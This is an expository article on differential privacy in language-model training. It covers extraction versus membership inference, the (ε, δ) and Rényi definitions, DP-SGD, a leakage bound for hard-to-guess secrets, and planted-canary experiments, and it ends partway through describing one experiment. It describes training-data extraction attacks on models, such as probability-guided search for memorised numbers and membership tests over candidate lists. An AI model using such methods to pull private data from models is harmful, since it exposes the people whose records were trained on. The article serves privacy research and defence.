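# Rare secrets in differentially private language models: why unlikely training sentences are hard to extract, and where the protection ends

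## Extraction, guessing and the differential privacy guarantee

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train language models on large collections of writing, some of it private, such as e-mails, support chats and medical notes. A trained model sometimes reproduces a passage from that writing word for word. Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on the training procedure that limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases, and it has since become the standard formal definition of privacy in machine learning.

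The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the condition is. Smaller values give more privacy but tend to reduce accuracy, so developers often settle for an ε of 8 or more. At that level, an attacker may still be able to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Stock, Shilov and colleagues showed in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2022) that an unlikely secret in the record, such as a random number, can still be very hard to recover because it was hard to guess before anyone trained the model.

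### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the example of "Mary had a little" in *The Secret Sharer*. A model of English gives "lamb" a high probability as the next word and "the" a low one, although "the" is a much more common word.

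Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually followed in the training text more probable. A sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so modest increases in them compound. Suppose one record contains the words "My card number is" and then sixteen random digits. A model trained without that record has no information about which digits are correct. If it gives each digit a probability of 1/10, the full number has probability 10⁻¹⁶. If training on the record lifts the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the full number has probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, and anyone who types the opening words gets the card number about one time in five.

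To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. A sequence with probability p therefore turns up after about 1/p attempts. Most services also reshape the probabilities before drawing. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, describe the usual steps. A "temperature" setting sharpens or flattens the distribution, and the software discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With k = 1, called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. In the card example, this would print the number every time, since each correct digit is the most probable token. But if any token of the secret falls outside the top k, that sampling method can never produce the secret from that prompt.

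Extraction does not require a large model or much repetition. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to a small financial news dataset, and their model completed the number from its first few digits.

### Holding the number and looking for it

Suppose a bank trains a support assistant on its chat logs, one of which contains a customer's card number. One attacker has bought that number on a list of stolen cards and wants to know whether the bank trained on a chat containing it. Answering this yes-or-no question is called membership inference. The attacker can feed the number to the model and compare its probability with those of other numbers in the same format. An unusually high probability suggests that the chat was in the training data.

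Another attacker has the same model but has never seen the card number. This attacker can only prompt the model or examine its parameters to try to recover the sixteen digits. This is extraction, and the text the attacker wants is the secret. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, describe the difference as one of knowledge. An auditor who planted a secret can read the probabilities the model assigns to exactly that text, whereas an attacker trying to extract it does not know which text to look up.

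Membership inference can be one stage of an extraction attack. Stock and colleagues describe a 2021 attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which the attackers generated 200,000 samples with each of several sampling strategies, then used membership tests to pick out the most likely training sentences. In the best variant, 66% of the top hundred were genuine. The tests helped because the model had already generated those sentences, so they would not help an attacker find a card number that never appears among the samples.

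How much membership alone matters depends on the data. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, observe that differential privacy most naturally protects against membership inference, and that in many settings learning that someone was in a data set is not much of a breach. It would be a serious breach for the patients of a specialist clinic. The attacker with the stolen card list would gain little from learning that a card was in the training data, because the attacker already has the card numbers.

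### Two senses of "rare"

Researchers use "rare" for two unrelated properties. Carlini and colleagues are concerned with sequences that occur once or a few times in the training data. Stock and colleagues use "rarest" to describe the samples a model is least likely to produce by chance.

For the purpose of guessing, a text is improbable if a model trained without it would hardly ever output it. Carlini and colleagues contrast "Mary had a little lamb" with "correct horse battery staple". Any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to the nursery rhyme, even if only the string of unrelated words was in its training data. Stock and colleagues measure improbability in bits. A secret that an attack would output with probability p₀ has log₂(1/p₀) bits, and an attacker needs about 1/p₀ tries to hit on it. A random sixteen-digit number has about 53 bits. Each try may also take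 effort to check, since a guessed phone number is of no use until somebody dials it.

The number of bits in a secret depends on what the attacker already knows. A ten-digit phone number has about 33 bits, but only 23 once the attacker knows the area code. Real card numbers have fewer than 53, because the leading digits identify the issuer and the last one is a check digit. Che and colleagues build this into their definition by computing the chance of guessing the secret given everything the attacker knows, including the rest of the training data.

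Occurring in only one record does not make a text harder to guess, but it lets a guarantee about single records apply to the text, because removing that record removes the text from the data entirely.

A random card number in a single chat is the favourable case because it is hard to guess and appears in only one record. The password 123456789 might also appear in only one record, but it is among the first guesses anybody would try. A random access key pasted into two hundred e-mails is hard to guess, but deleting one of the e-mails leaves 199 copies. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) gives three reasons why attackers can still get sensitive data out of privately trained language models: the surrounding text may reveal the data, similar data may appear elsewhere in the training set, or the data may have been easy to guess. The second reason concerns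 repetition, while in the other two the secret was too predictable, either from its context or on its own.

### The definition

Differential privacy limits only the difference that a person's participation makes. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate this with a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, but they would have risen whether or not this smoker took part, so Dwork and Roth do not count the finding as a leak of the smoker's data.

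The formal version compares two data sets, D and D′, that are neighbours, meaning that they are identical except that one contains a single extra record. Let M be the training procedure. It involves random choices, so the same data can lead to different models. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours in either order and for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

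With δ = 0, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. At ε = 0 the result cannot depend on the data, so the model learns nothing from it. The probabilities are over the random choices made in training, so differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and nobody can establish it by inspecting one finished model.

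The small additive term δ allows outcomes where the factor does not hold. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes the worst case, in which each record has probability δ of causing the procedure to release something that could only have come from that record. The expected number of exposures among n records is then δn, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n.

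Some researchers define neighbours differently, as two data sets that differ by the replacement of one record. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, treat replacement as a removal followed by an addition, and Ponomareva and colleagues accordingly consider this kind of guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε. The guarantees in two papers that both report ε = 8 may therefore differ in strength.

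The definition covers sets of models, and a property called post-processing extends its guarantee to attacks. No computation on the finished model can weaken the guarantee, as long as it does not go back to the private data. Fioretto and colleagues prove this in a few lines, and their argument can be restated for extraction. For each possible model, an attack that makes no random choices either outputs the secret or does not. If S is the set of models for which it does, the attack succeeds exactly when training produces a model in S, and the definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of S. An attack that makes random choices is a weighted mixture of attacks that do not, so the same limit holds for it.

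The guarantee thus covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds whether the attacker sends a million prompts or reads the parameters directly. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) even allows for an attacker who knows the training method, holds the parameters and controls all the other records.

### The simplest case: ε = 8 and δ = 0

For a given attack and a given secret, the prior probability p₀ is the chance that the attack outputs the secret when the developers trained the model without the record that contains it. The posterior probability p₁ is the chance when they trained with it. Putting the set S from the argument above into the definition, with δ = 0, gives

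p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀

Cummings and colleagues trace this rule to earlier work by Balle and co-authors, who proved it for an attacker who knows every record except the one under attack. It limits the leakage, log(p₁/p₀), to ε. In bits, ε = 8 comes to about 11.5, so a secret that starts with 53 bits keeps at least 41 of them. Here is the limit for several secrets at ε = 8, where every value is equally likely and the attacker makes one guess:

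| Secret | Bits | Prior p₀ | Limit on posterior p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 16-digit number | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Random 10-digit number | 33 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Phone number with known area code | 23 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Four-digit PIN | 13 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.30 |
| One value in a thousand | 10 | 10⁻³ | none (2.98) |

The factor is 2,981 in every row. It can make the card number thousands of times easier to guess, but the attacker's chance of success is still at most about one in three trillion. This limit rises in proportion to the number of distinct guesses. A million guesses at the card number have a combined prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which raises the limit to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

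For the secret with a thousand possible values, the rule gives an upper limit of 2.98, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Applying the definition to the attack's failures gives a useful limit. Without the record in the training data, the attack fails 99.9% of the time, so with it the attack must still fail at least 0.999 × e⁻⁸ of the time, or about once in 3,000 tries. Che and colleagues combine both limits into min(1, e^ε κ, 1 − e^−ε(1 − κ)), where κ is the best chance of naming the secret in the allowed number of guesses without access to the model. For κ = 0.001 and ε = 8, the attack can succeed at most 99.97% of the time.

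Liu and colleagues quote a tighter limit of e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀), plus δ. When neighbours differ by replacement and the thousand values are equally likely, this lowers the limit to 75%, which is still too high to offer much protection.

The attacker with the stolen card list is in a similar position. Suppose this attacker starts with even odds that the bank trained on the chat. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most 2,981, so the attacker could in principle end up 99.97% sure. Actual attacks may be much less accurate, but the guarantee at ε = 8 does not rule out that level of certainty. With the same ε and the same training run, the other attacker's chance of finding the number stays below one in a trillion.

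Differential privacy limits only the ratio p₁/p₀. Liu and colleagues stress that this puts no useful ceiling on p₁ when p₀ is already high, so a privately trained model may well recite a famous passage.

### What counts as a record

Developers choose what counts as a "record", which is the unit of privacy. In language modelling, the unit may be a fixed-length sequence of tokens, a document, or everything a particular user wrote. The same ε is a much stronger guarantee when the unit is a user than when it is a sequence.

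When a secret spans several records, a weaker guarantee called group privacy applies. Removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing k records changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). If δ is above zero, it grows to k × e^(kε) × δ. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a user with twenty training examples, each with a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. For the user as a whole, this becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The factor e⁴⁰ is about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is more than there are sixteen-digit numbers. So if the user's card number appeared in all twenty examples, group privacy would no longer limit the chance of extracting it.

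Training with the user as the unit avoids this, since all twenty examples then form one record. It does not help when the secret also appears in other users' records, for example when a support agent repeats the card number in a message that the bank files under the agent's account.

### One step of DP-SGD

Developers normally obtain the guarantee with an algorithm called DP-SGD, in the form Abadi and colleagues gave it in 2016. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the software computes the gradient for a batch of examples, a list of numbers that indicates how to shift each parameter to make those examples more probable, and then shifts the parameters a little in that direction. Nothing limits how much a single example can contribute, and an example full of hard-to-predict digits tends to contribute a large gradient.

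DP-SGD changes the step as follows.

1. **Sample.** The software includes each of the N examples in the batch independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size. Most steps therefore do not touch a given example.
2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient g for every example in the batch and divides it by max(1, ‖g‖/C). Gradients of length C or less stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C.
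3. **Add noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. C is the most that one example can contribute to the sum, so σ sets the size of the noise relative to that maximum. The software divides the total by L and updates the parameters.
4. **Account.** A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, adds up the privacy cost of all the steps so far.

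Composition bounds the total privacy loss. If one procedure has privacy parameter ε₁ and another has ε₂, releasing both results has a privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Releasing the final parameters adds no further loss, because they are computed only from the noisy gradients and post-processing can't weaken the guarantee.

Adding up the privacy loss from thousands of training steps gives a very large total, and much of the progress in this field has come from calculating tighter bounds. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so a given example takes part in about a hundred steps. The best general composition theorem of the time gave ε ≈ 9.34. Their own accountant, which tracks the noise more closely, gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same training, reducing the factor e^ε from about 11,000 to 3.5. A reported ε is a proven upper limit, so the real exposure may be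 lower. The proof also has to match what the software does. Abadi and colleagues note that their analysis assumes independent sampling, while for efficiency they shuffle the examples and divide them into groups.

The rule p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ requires δ = 0, which the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD cannot achieve, so the limit becomes e^ε × p₀ + δ. Stock and colleagues report privacy budgets for one of their experiments at δ = 3 × 10⁻⁷. With that δ and ε = 8, the limit for the random card number is 3 × 10⁻¹³ + 3 × 10⁻⁷. The δ term is a million times larger than the first term, and making the secret longer does not reduce it.

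This floor comes from how the guarantee is stated. One run of DP-SGD satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs, with a smaller δ requiring a larger ε. For a long secret, a pair with a tiny δ can give a much tighter limit than the pair developers usually report. Rényi differential privacy, a form of the guarantee that describes the same run through a family of divergences, gives a limit on p₁ with no additive term.

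## How much a trained model can reveal of a random secret

With Gaussian noise, no single factor e^ε bounds how much one record can change the probability of every possible trained model. Some models far out in the tails of the noise are a million times more likely with a given record than without it, and the ratio grows without limit further out. These models almost never occur, and an (ε, δ) guarantee assigns them to δ, where they count as complete failures. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed averaging over all the ratios instead, with extra weight on the large ones. Stock and colleagues used that average to derive a limit on extraction that gets stricter as the secret gets harder to guess.

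### Rényi divergence

Let P be the distribution of models that training produces with the record, and Q the distribution without it. For a particular model x, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the factor by which the record makes x more likely. The Rényi divergence of order α, for any α above 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^α]

where E is the average over models x drawn from Q, and log is the natural logarithm. If the record makes no difference, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0.

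The higher the order α, the more weight the divergence gives to extreme ratios. Suppose a record raises the probability of one particular model from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of all other models unchanged. The divergence of order 2 is only 0.69, because such a rare model adds little to the average. At order 10 it is 6.1, and as α grows it approaches log 1,000, or 6.9. The divergence never falls as α rises, and in the limit it equals the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the ε of a guarantee with δ = 0.

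A training procedure satisfies Rényi differential privacy of order α with parameter d_α if D_α is at most d_α for every pair of neighbouring data sets, in both directions. The procedure has a value of d_α for each order α, so its guarantee is a curve.

For Gaussian noise, the curve is a straight line. Mironov shows that if one record can shift a result by at most 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then d_α = α/(2σ²). The curves of successive steps add up at each order α, so two hundred steps of DP-SGD with σ = 5, each using every record, give d_α = 200 × α/50 = 4α. If each step uses a random batch instead, the curve is lower and no longer straight, and the privacy accountant computes it numerically for a list of orders. In one of Mironov's examples, a list of just thirteen orders gave almost the same limits as the best possible choice of α.

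As before, no computation on the trained model (post-processing) can increase the divergence. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (Sato, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs of this property, the addition rule and the Gaussian formula.

### From models to a limit on extraction

Training followed by an attack is a procedure with two outcomes: the attack either outputs the secret, with probability p₁ or p₀, or fails. By post-processing, the divergence between these two-outcome distributions is also at most d_α. Written out, this means

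p₁^α × p₀^(1−α) + (1 − p₁)^α × (1 − p₀)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)d_α)

The part of the sum that belongs to failed attacks can't be negative, so the inequality still holds without it. Solving for p₁ gives

p₁ ≤ (e^(d_α) × p₀)^((α−1)/α)

Stock and colleagues call this probability preservation. Mironov proves it for any event, using Hölder's inequality, and credits it to earlier cryptography work by Langlois, Stehlé and Steinfeld. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, derive the same limit for an attacker who knows every other record and the distribution the secret was drawn from.

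Taking logarithms makes the inequality easier to read:

log(1/p₁) ≥ (1 − 1/α) × (log(1/p₀) − d_α)

The quantity log(1/p₀) is the length of the secret in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. At order α, the secret may lose d_α nats and then a further share 1/α of what is left. The leakage, log(p₁/p₀), is the difference between the original length and the remainder, so it is at most d_α(α − 1)/α + log(1/p₀)/α. This holds at every order for which the run has a guarantee, and the lowest of these limits is the one that counts:

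L(p₀) = min over α > 1 of [ d_α(α − 1)/α + log(1/p₀)/α ]

This is the leakage bound of Stock and colleagues. Raising the order α increases the part of the bound that comes from d_α and reduces the part that comes from the secret's length, so the best order is higher for secrets that are harder to guess. If training has a finite ε with δ = 0, letting α grow without limit gives a leakage of at most ε, which is the rule p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ again.

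### A worked example

For a random sixteen-digit card number, ln(1/p₀) is 36.8. In the run with d_α = 4α, the limit on p₁ for such a number is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ at order 2, 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ at order 3 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ at order 5. Order 10 gives no limit, because d₁₀ = 40 is greater than 36.8.

A little calculus finds the best order for any secret. With d_α = 4α, the expression to minimise is 4(α − 1) + ln(1/p₀)/α. Its minimum is at α = √ln(1/p₀)/2, where it equals 4√ln(1/p₀) − 4. The limit on extraction is then

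p₁ ≤ exp(−(√ln(1/p₀) − 2)²)

The formula applies only if ln(1/p₀) is above 4, since otherwise the best order would not be above 1. It therefore gives no guarantee for a secret that an attacker has more than about a 1 in 55 chance of guessing.

| Secret | Bits | Prior p₀ | Most that can leak, in bits | Share of the secret | Limit on p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, at even odds | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 100% | none |
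| One value in a thousand | 10 | 10⁻³ | 9.4 | 94% | 0.67 |
| Four-digit PIN | 13 | 10⁻⁴ | 11.7 | 88% | 0.34 |
| Random 10-digit number | 33 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 21.9 | 66% | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Random 16-digit number | 53 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 29.3 | 55% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Two random 16-digit numbers | 106 | 10⁻³² | 43.8 | 41% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

This is a weak guarantee, equivalent to an ε of about 19 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Balle and colleagues give a general formula for straight-line curves, d_α = ρα, that replaces the 2 with √ρ. A run with such a curve and ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁶ has a ρ of about 0.91, which lowers the limit on p₁ for the card number to about 4 × 10⁻¹².

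### Longer secrets

In the table, the number of bits that can leak rises with the length of the secret, but the share falls. Stock and colleagues prove that this holds for every curve d_α. For a fixed order α, the limit on leakage is a straight line in the number of bits, with slope 1/α. Taking the lowest of these lines at each length gives a curve that never falls but becomes flatter. The limit on p₁ never rises as the secret gets longer.

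The ratio p₁/p₀ can therefore be larger for rare events, even though p₁ stays smaller. Mironov illustrates this with a guarantee of d_α = 0.1 at order 10. An event with probability one in a thousand can become at most 2.2 times as likely, and an event with probability one in a million can become at most 4.4 times as likely.

Extra guesses raise the limit more slowly than when δ = 0. In the example, a million guesses at the card number raise the limit on p₁ from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of about 6,000 instead of a million.

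The formula also covers an attacker who only needs to get close to the secret. Balle and colleagues count a guess as a success if it falls within a chosen distance of the secret, and they set p₀ to the best chance of success without the model. If success allows at most one wrong digit in the card number, a guess succeeds for 145 of the 10¹⁶ possible numbers, and the limit on p₁ rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

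Background knowledge matters much more. Suppose the attacker knows the six issuer digits of a real card number and can calculate the check digit. Nine digits remain unknown, so p₀ is 10⁻⁹ and the limit is about 0.0015, more than twenty thousand times higher than for sixteen random digits. At such a weak privacy setting, the protection depends heavily on how much of the secret the attacker doesn't know.

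The relevant p₀ is always the prior probability of the true answer, which can be small even when a question has only two possible answers. Stock and colleagues consider whether somebody owns a particular object. If hardly anybody owns it, the prior probability of "yes" is small.

### A limit in one direction only

Probability preservation also works in reverse. Training on a record can't make an outcome arbitrarily less likely, and the limit on that decrease is

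log(p₀/p₁) ≤ d_α + log(1/p₀)/(α − 1)

The right-hand side is larger than the limit on an increase at the same order, so a guarantee about changes in both directions has to use the right-hand side. Mironov's conversion from Rényi to (ε, δ) privacy gives the same value for ε when δ equals p₀. For the card number in the example, the two-sided limit is 28.3 nats and L(p₀) is 20.3. Using L(p₀) instead lowers the limit on p₁ by 8 nats, a factor of about 3,000.

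Stock and colleagues argue that an attacker gains little from a decrease in a sequence's probability. If training makes many wrong card numbers less likely, some of their lost probability may go to the correct number, but L(p₀) already limits how much that number can gain, whatever the cause. A decrease might also reveal that a record was absent from training, but an attacker learns less from absence than from presence, because a company may hold a customer's chat without having used it for that model.

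L(p₀) has another advantage in long training runs. As α approaches 1, the formula inside the minimum approaches log(1/p₀), so L(p₀) never exceeds the length of the secret, whereas the two-sided limit can. Stock and colleagues plot both for a 40-bit secret and noise of σ = 0.4. After enough training steps, the two-sided limit passes 40 bits and no longer restricts how much of the secret can leak, while L(p₀) still limits the leak to part of it.

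### What δ does to very rare secrets

Mironov's conversion turns a guarantee of order α into an (ε, δ) pair with ε = d_α + log(1/δ)/(α − 1). The developer chooses δ and then looks for the order that gives the smallest ε. For d_α = 4α and δ = 10⁻⁶, the result is ε ≈ 18.9, so e^ε is about 1.6 × 10⁸. The limit on extracting the card number becomes

p₁ ≤ 1.6 × 10⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.02 × 10⁻⁶

Nearly all of this total comes from δ. The Rényi limit for the same run is about sixteen times lower. For a secret made of two card numbers, the total stays at 10⁻⁶, while the Rényi limit drops to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

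*Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) gives a more accurate conversion formula, which lowers ε in the example from 18.9 to about 17.9. It doesn't solve the problem, because the δ term doesn't change.

The floor exists because an (ε, δ) guarantee allows, in the worst case, a procedure that publishes an entire record with probability δ, however long the secret in it is. Mironov distinguishes this kind of failure from a gradual one, in which larger privacy losses are increasingly unlikely. Both kinds can satisfy the same (ε, δ) guarantee. A finite Rényi divergence rules out full publication, because an outcome possible with the record but impossible without it makes the divergence infinite. DP-SGD fails gradually, but reducing its privacy curve to a single (ε, δ) pair discards that information.

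Choosing a different δ recovers most of it. At δ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁸, the same run has an ε of 20.3. The two terms are then equal for the card number and add up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is twice the Rényi limit. Mironov's proof shows that p₁ is at most the larger of the two terms, which removes the factor of two. In this example, the Rényi bound is therefore equivalent to picking the best δ for each secret. Doing that requires knowing the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps. An outsider who knows only that a model has ε = 19 at δ = 10⁻⁶ can't calculate a limit below 10⁻⁶ for any secret.

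### Testing every possible card number

The example allows accurate membership inference in the worst case, where the customer's chat pushes every gradient sum by the full clipping length C in a direction the attacker knows. The attacker is also assumed to see all 200 noisy sums, since the guarantee covers such attackers. The attacker subtracts the other records' contributions and averages the results. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 5C to about 0.35C, so the chat shifts the average by 2.8 standard deviations. If the chat is equally likely to be in or out of the data, the attacker can tell which with 92% accuracy. Even with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the accuracy is 75%.

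For the same run, the chance of extracting the card number is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. Stock and colleagues describe this as an intermediate regime, where membership is exposed but a sufficiently unpredictable secret remains hard to extract. Balle and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In their experiments with image classifiers, their reconstruction attack failed even at values of ε far too large to stop membership inference.

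The theorem also covers an attacker who tests all 10¹⁶ card numbers for presence in the training data and keeps the one with the highest score. The whole search is a computation on the output of training. If the chat was not in the data, the model has no information about the random card number, so the search finds it with probability p₀ = 10⁻¹⁶. Then p₁ can't exceed 6 × 10⁻⁸, however much computing power the attacker has.

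The search fails because of false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 8% of the numbers it checks is useful for a single card, but applied to every possible card number, it flags about 800 trillion wrong ones. Requiring stronger evidence reduces false alarms but makes the test miss the correct number more often. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it detects the correct number about 40% of the time and still flags ten trillion others. To expect only about one false alarm, the attacker needs a rate of 10⁻¹⁶. At that rate, the chance of detecting the correct number is at most 6 × 10⁻⁸, because probability preservation applies to this test as to any other event. Che and colleagues give the exact limit for Gaussian noise, which is about half that.

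The protection therefore comes from the number of candidates. An attacker with a list of a thousand stolen card numbers, one of which is the customer's, starts with p₀ = 1/1,000. The limit rises to 0.67, and the membership test becomes a practical way to find the right card.

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, treat membership inference and extraction as versions of one problem, in which the attacker must decide which of M possible values the record contained. Membership inference is the case M = 2. They find that the acceptable ε grows with M, and that a fairly large ε gives enough protection against extraction of a number with 10¹⁰ possible values.

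Their method limits the average amount of information the model contains about the secret. This average corresponds to the Rényi divergence of order 1, which is at most 4 nats in the example. For the card number, this limit gives a maximum success rate of about 12%. That rate is far higher than 6 × 10⁻⁸ because a 4-nat average allows a procedure that reveals all 36.8 nats about one time in nine and nothing otherwise. Rényi divergences of higher order give more weight to such rare, large disclosures, so limiting them rules that procedure out.

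### What the bound assumes

Stock and colleagues assume that the rest of the data contains no information about the secret. The inequality holds without this assumption, but using 10⁻¹⁶ for p₀ depends on it. If another document gives the first twelve digits of the card number, a model trained without the chat may already produce those digits, leaving only four to guess, and p₀ could be as high as one in ten thousand. Related text can also raise p₀ without repeating any part of the secret. In an example from Stock and colleagues, a model that has seen "dog drinks water" may give "cat drinks milk" a higher probability because the sentences have the same structure. The assumption is easy to check for a random number, but nobody knows exactly how likely a sentence in ordinary language would have been without the record.

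The secret must also occur in only one record. For a repeated secret, only the weaker group privacy guarantee applies.

The probabilities p₀ and p₁ are averages over any randomness in training and the attack. A developer usually releases one model, which may reveal more than average, but the average still limits how often training can produce a very bad model. If p₁ is at most 6.4 × 10⁻⁸, the chance that training produces a model from which the attack gets the card number at least half the time is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in eight million. Balle and colleagues point out that a guarantee with δ = 0 can limit the attacker's success for every model that training might produce. Rényi differential privacy can't do this, because it allows large privacy losses if they are rare enough.

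Stock and colleagues measured the variation between runs by training 10,000 copies of a very simple language model on a ten-digit number. At a noise level of σ = 2.875, the natural logarithm of the secret's probability had a mean of about −22.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. A model one standard deviation above the mean assigned the secret about 4.5 times the typical probability. Only a hundred of that model's parameters affected the result, so the variation in a large language model could be quite different.

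## Random numbers planted in training data, 2019 to 2026

The leakage bound limits how much training can reveal in the worst case. To measure how much a model reveals in practice, researchers plant a secret in the training data and look for it in the trained model. They draw the secret at random, so they know exactly how hard it would be to guess without the model. Carlini and colleagues introduced this test and called the planted secret a canary.

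### Canaries and exposure

A canary has a fixed format with gaps filled by random values. In "The random number is 281265017", the nine digits are random, so there are a billion possible canaries. The researchers add one to the training data, train the model as usual, and compare the probability it assigns to that sentence with the probabilities it assigns to the others. Random digits do not help a model predict financial news, so a much higher probability for the planted number is a sign of memorisation.

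Carlini and colleagues express this preference as a number called exposure. They rank all possible canaries from most to least probable and calculate

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A nine-digit canary has an exposure of 29.9 if it ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying the most probable numbers first. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives about 1 as the exposure to expect when the model has memorised nothing, but single readings vary a lot. Without memorisation, the chance of an exposure of x or more is 2⁻ˣ, so one canary in eight reaches 3 by chance.

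Scoring a billion sentences takes a long time, so Carlini and colleagues usually score a sample, fit a smooth curve to the results and estimate the rank from the curve. These estimates can slightly exceed the true maximum.

A model may not readily print a planted number even when it ranks that number highly. In one experiment the planted number ranked first out of a billion, but greedy decoding would have gone wrong at the first digit, because the number began with 2 and the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities can do better by always extending the most probable partial number found so far. This search found a memorised nine-digit canary with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In tests on many models, it always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

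Carlini and colleagues also checked that real secrets behave like planted ones. They trained models without differential privacy on the e-mails of individual Enron employees, some of whom had sent credit card or social security numbers. The search recovered three of the ten secrets they examined.

### Private training in 2019

To test private training, Carlini and colleagues used a small network of about 600,000 parameters that predicts text one character at a time. The training data was a few megabytes of financial news with one canary added. They trained seven models with clipping and noise for 100 passes over the data, using δ = 10⁻⁹. Six were trained with RMSProp, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, because it produced models that predicted text much better than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

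| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure | Number extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 | no |
| Private, RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 | no |
| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 | no |
| Private, RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 | no |
| Private, RMSProp | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.32 | 3.2 | no |
| Private, RMSProp | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 | no |
| Private, SGD | infinite | 2.11 | 3.6 | no |
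| Not private, SGD | – | 1.86 | 9.5 | no |
| Not private, RMSProp | – | 1.17 | 31.0 | yes |

For a nine-digit number, the rule p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ no longer limits p₁ once ε passes 20.7. The first three runs therefore had a useful guarantee, and the other private runs had practically none. Exposure hardly differed between the two groups, and even at an ε of a billion it was only 2.8, a level that a model that had memorised nothing would reach about one time in seven. Carlini and colleagues concluded that, in practice, clipping combined with a very small amount of noise does much to prevent memorisation.

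Private models learn less from their data in general, but the table gives some evidence that this is not why they failed to memorise the number. The non-private SGD model predicted text worse than all six private RMSProp models, yet its exposure was 9.5, a value that would occur by chance about once in 700 tries.

The experiment does not separate the effects of clipping and noise. At ε = 10⁹ there was almost no noise, but clipping still limited how far the canary could move the parameters at each step. The table reports one exposure value per setting, which rules out wholesale memorisation like that in the last row, but not a small or occasional leak.

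### A ten-digit number with nothing else to learn

Exposure compares the canary with other candidate numbers, whereas the leakage bound limits p₁, the probability that an attack outputs the secret. Stock and colleagues measured p₁ directly in 2022.

Stock and colleagues began with the simple n-gram model that they had trained on a ten-digit number to measure the variation between runs. The model predicts each digit from the ones before it, and the number was its only training data. Every training step used the number, with clipping at C = 1 and noise levels σ between 0.5 and 10. To estimate p₁, they averaged the probabilities that 10,000 models at each noise level assigned to the number. The prior probability was exactly 10⁻¹⁰, since every digit was equally likely before training.

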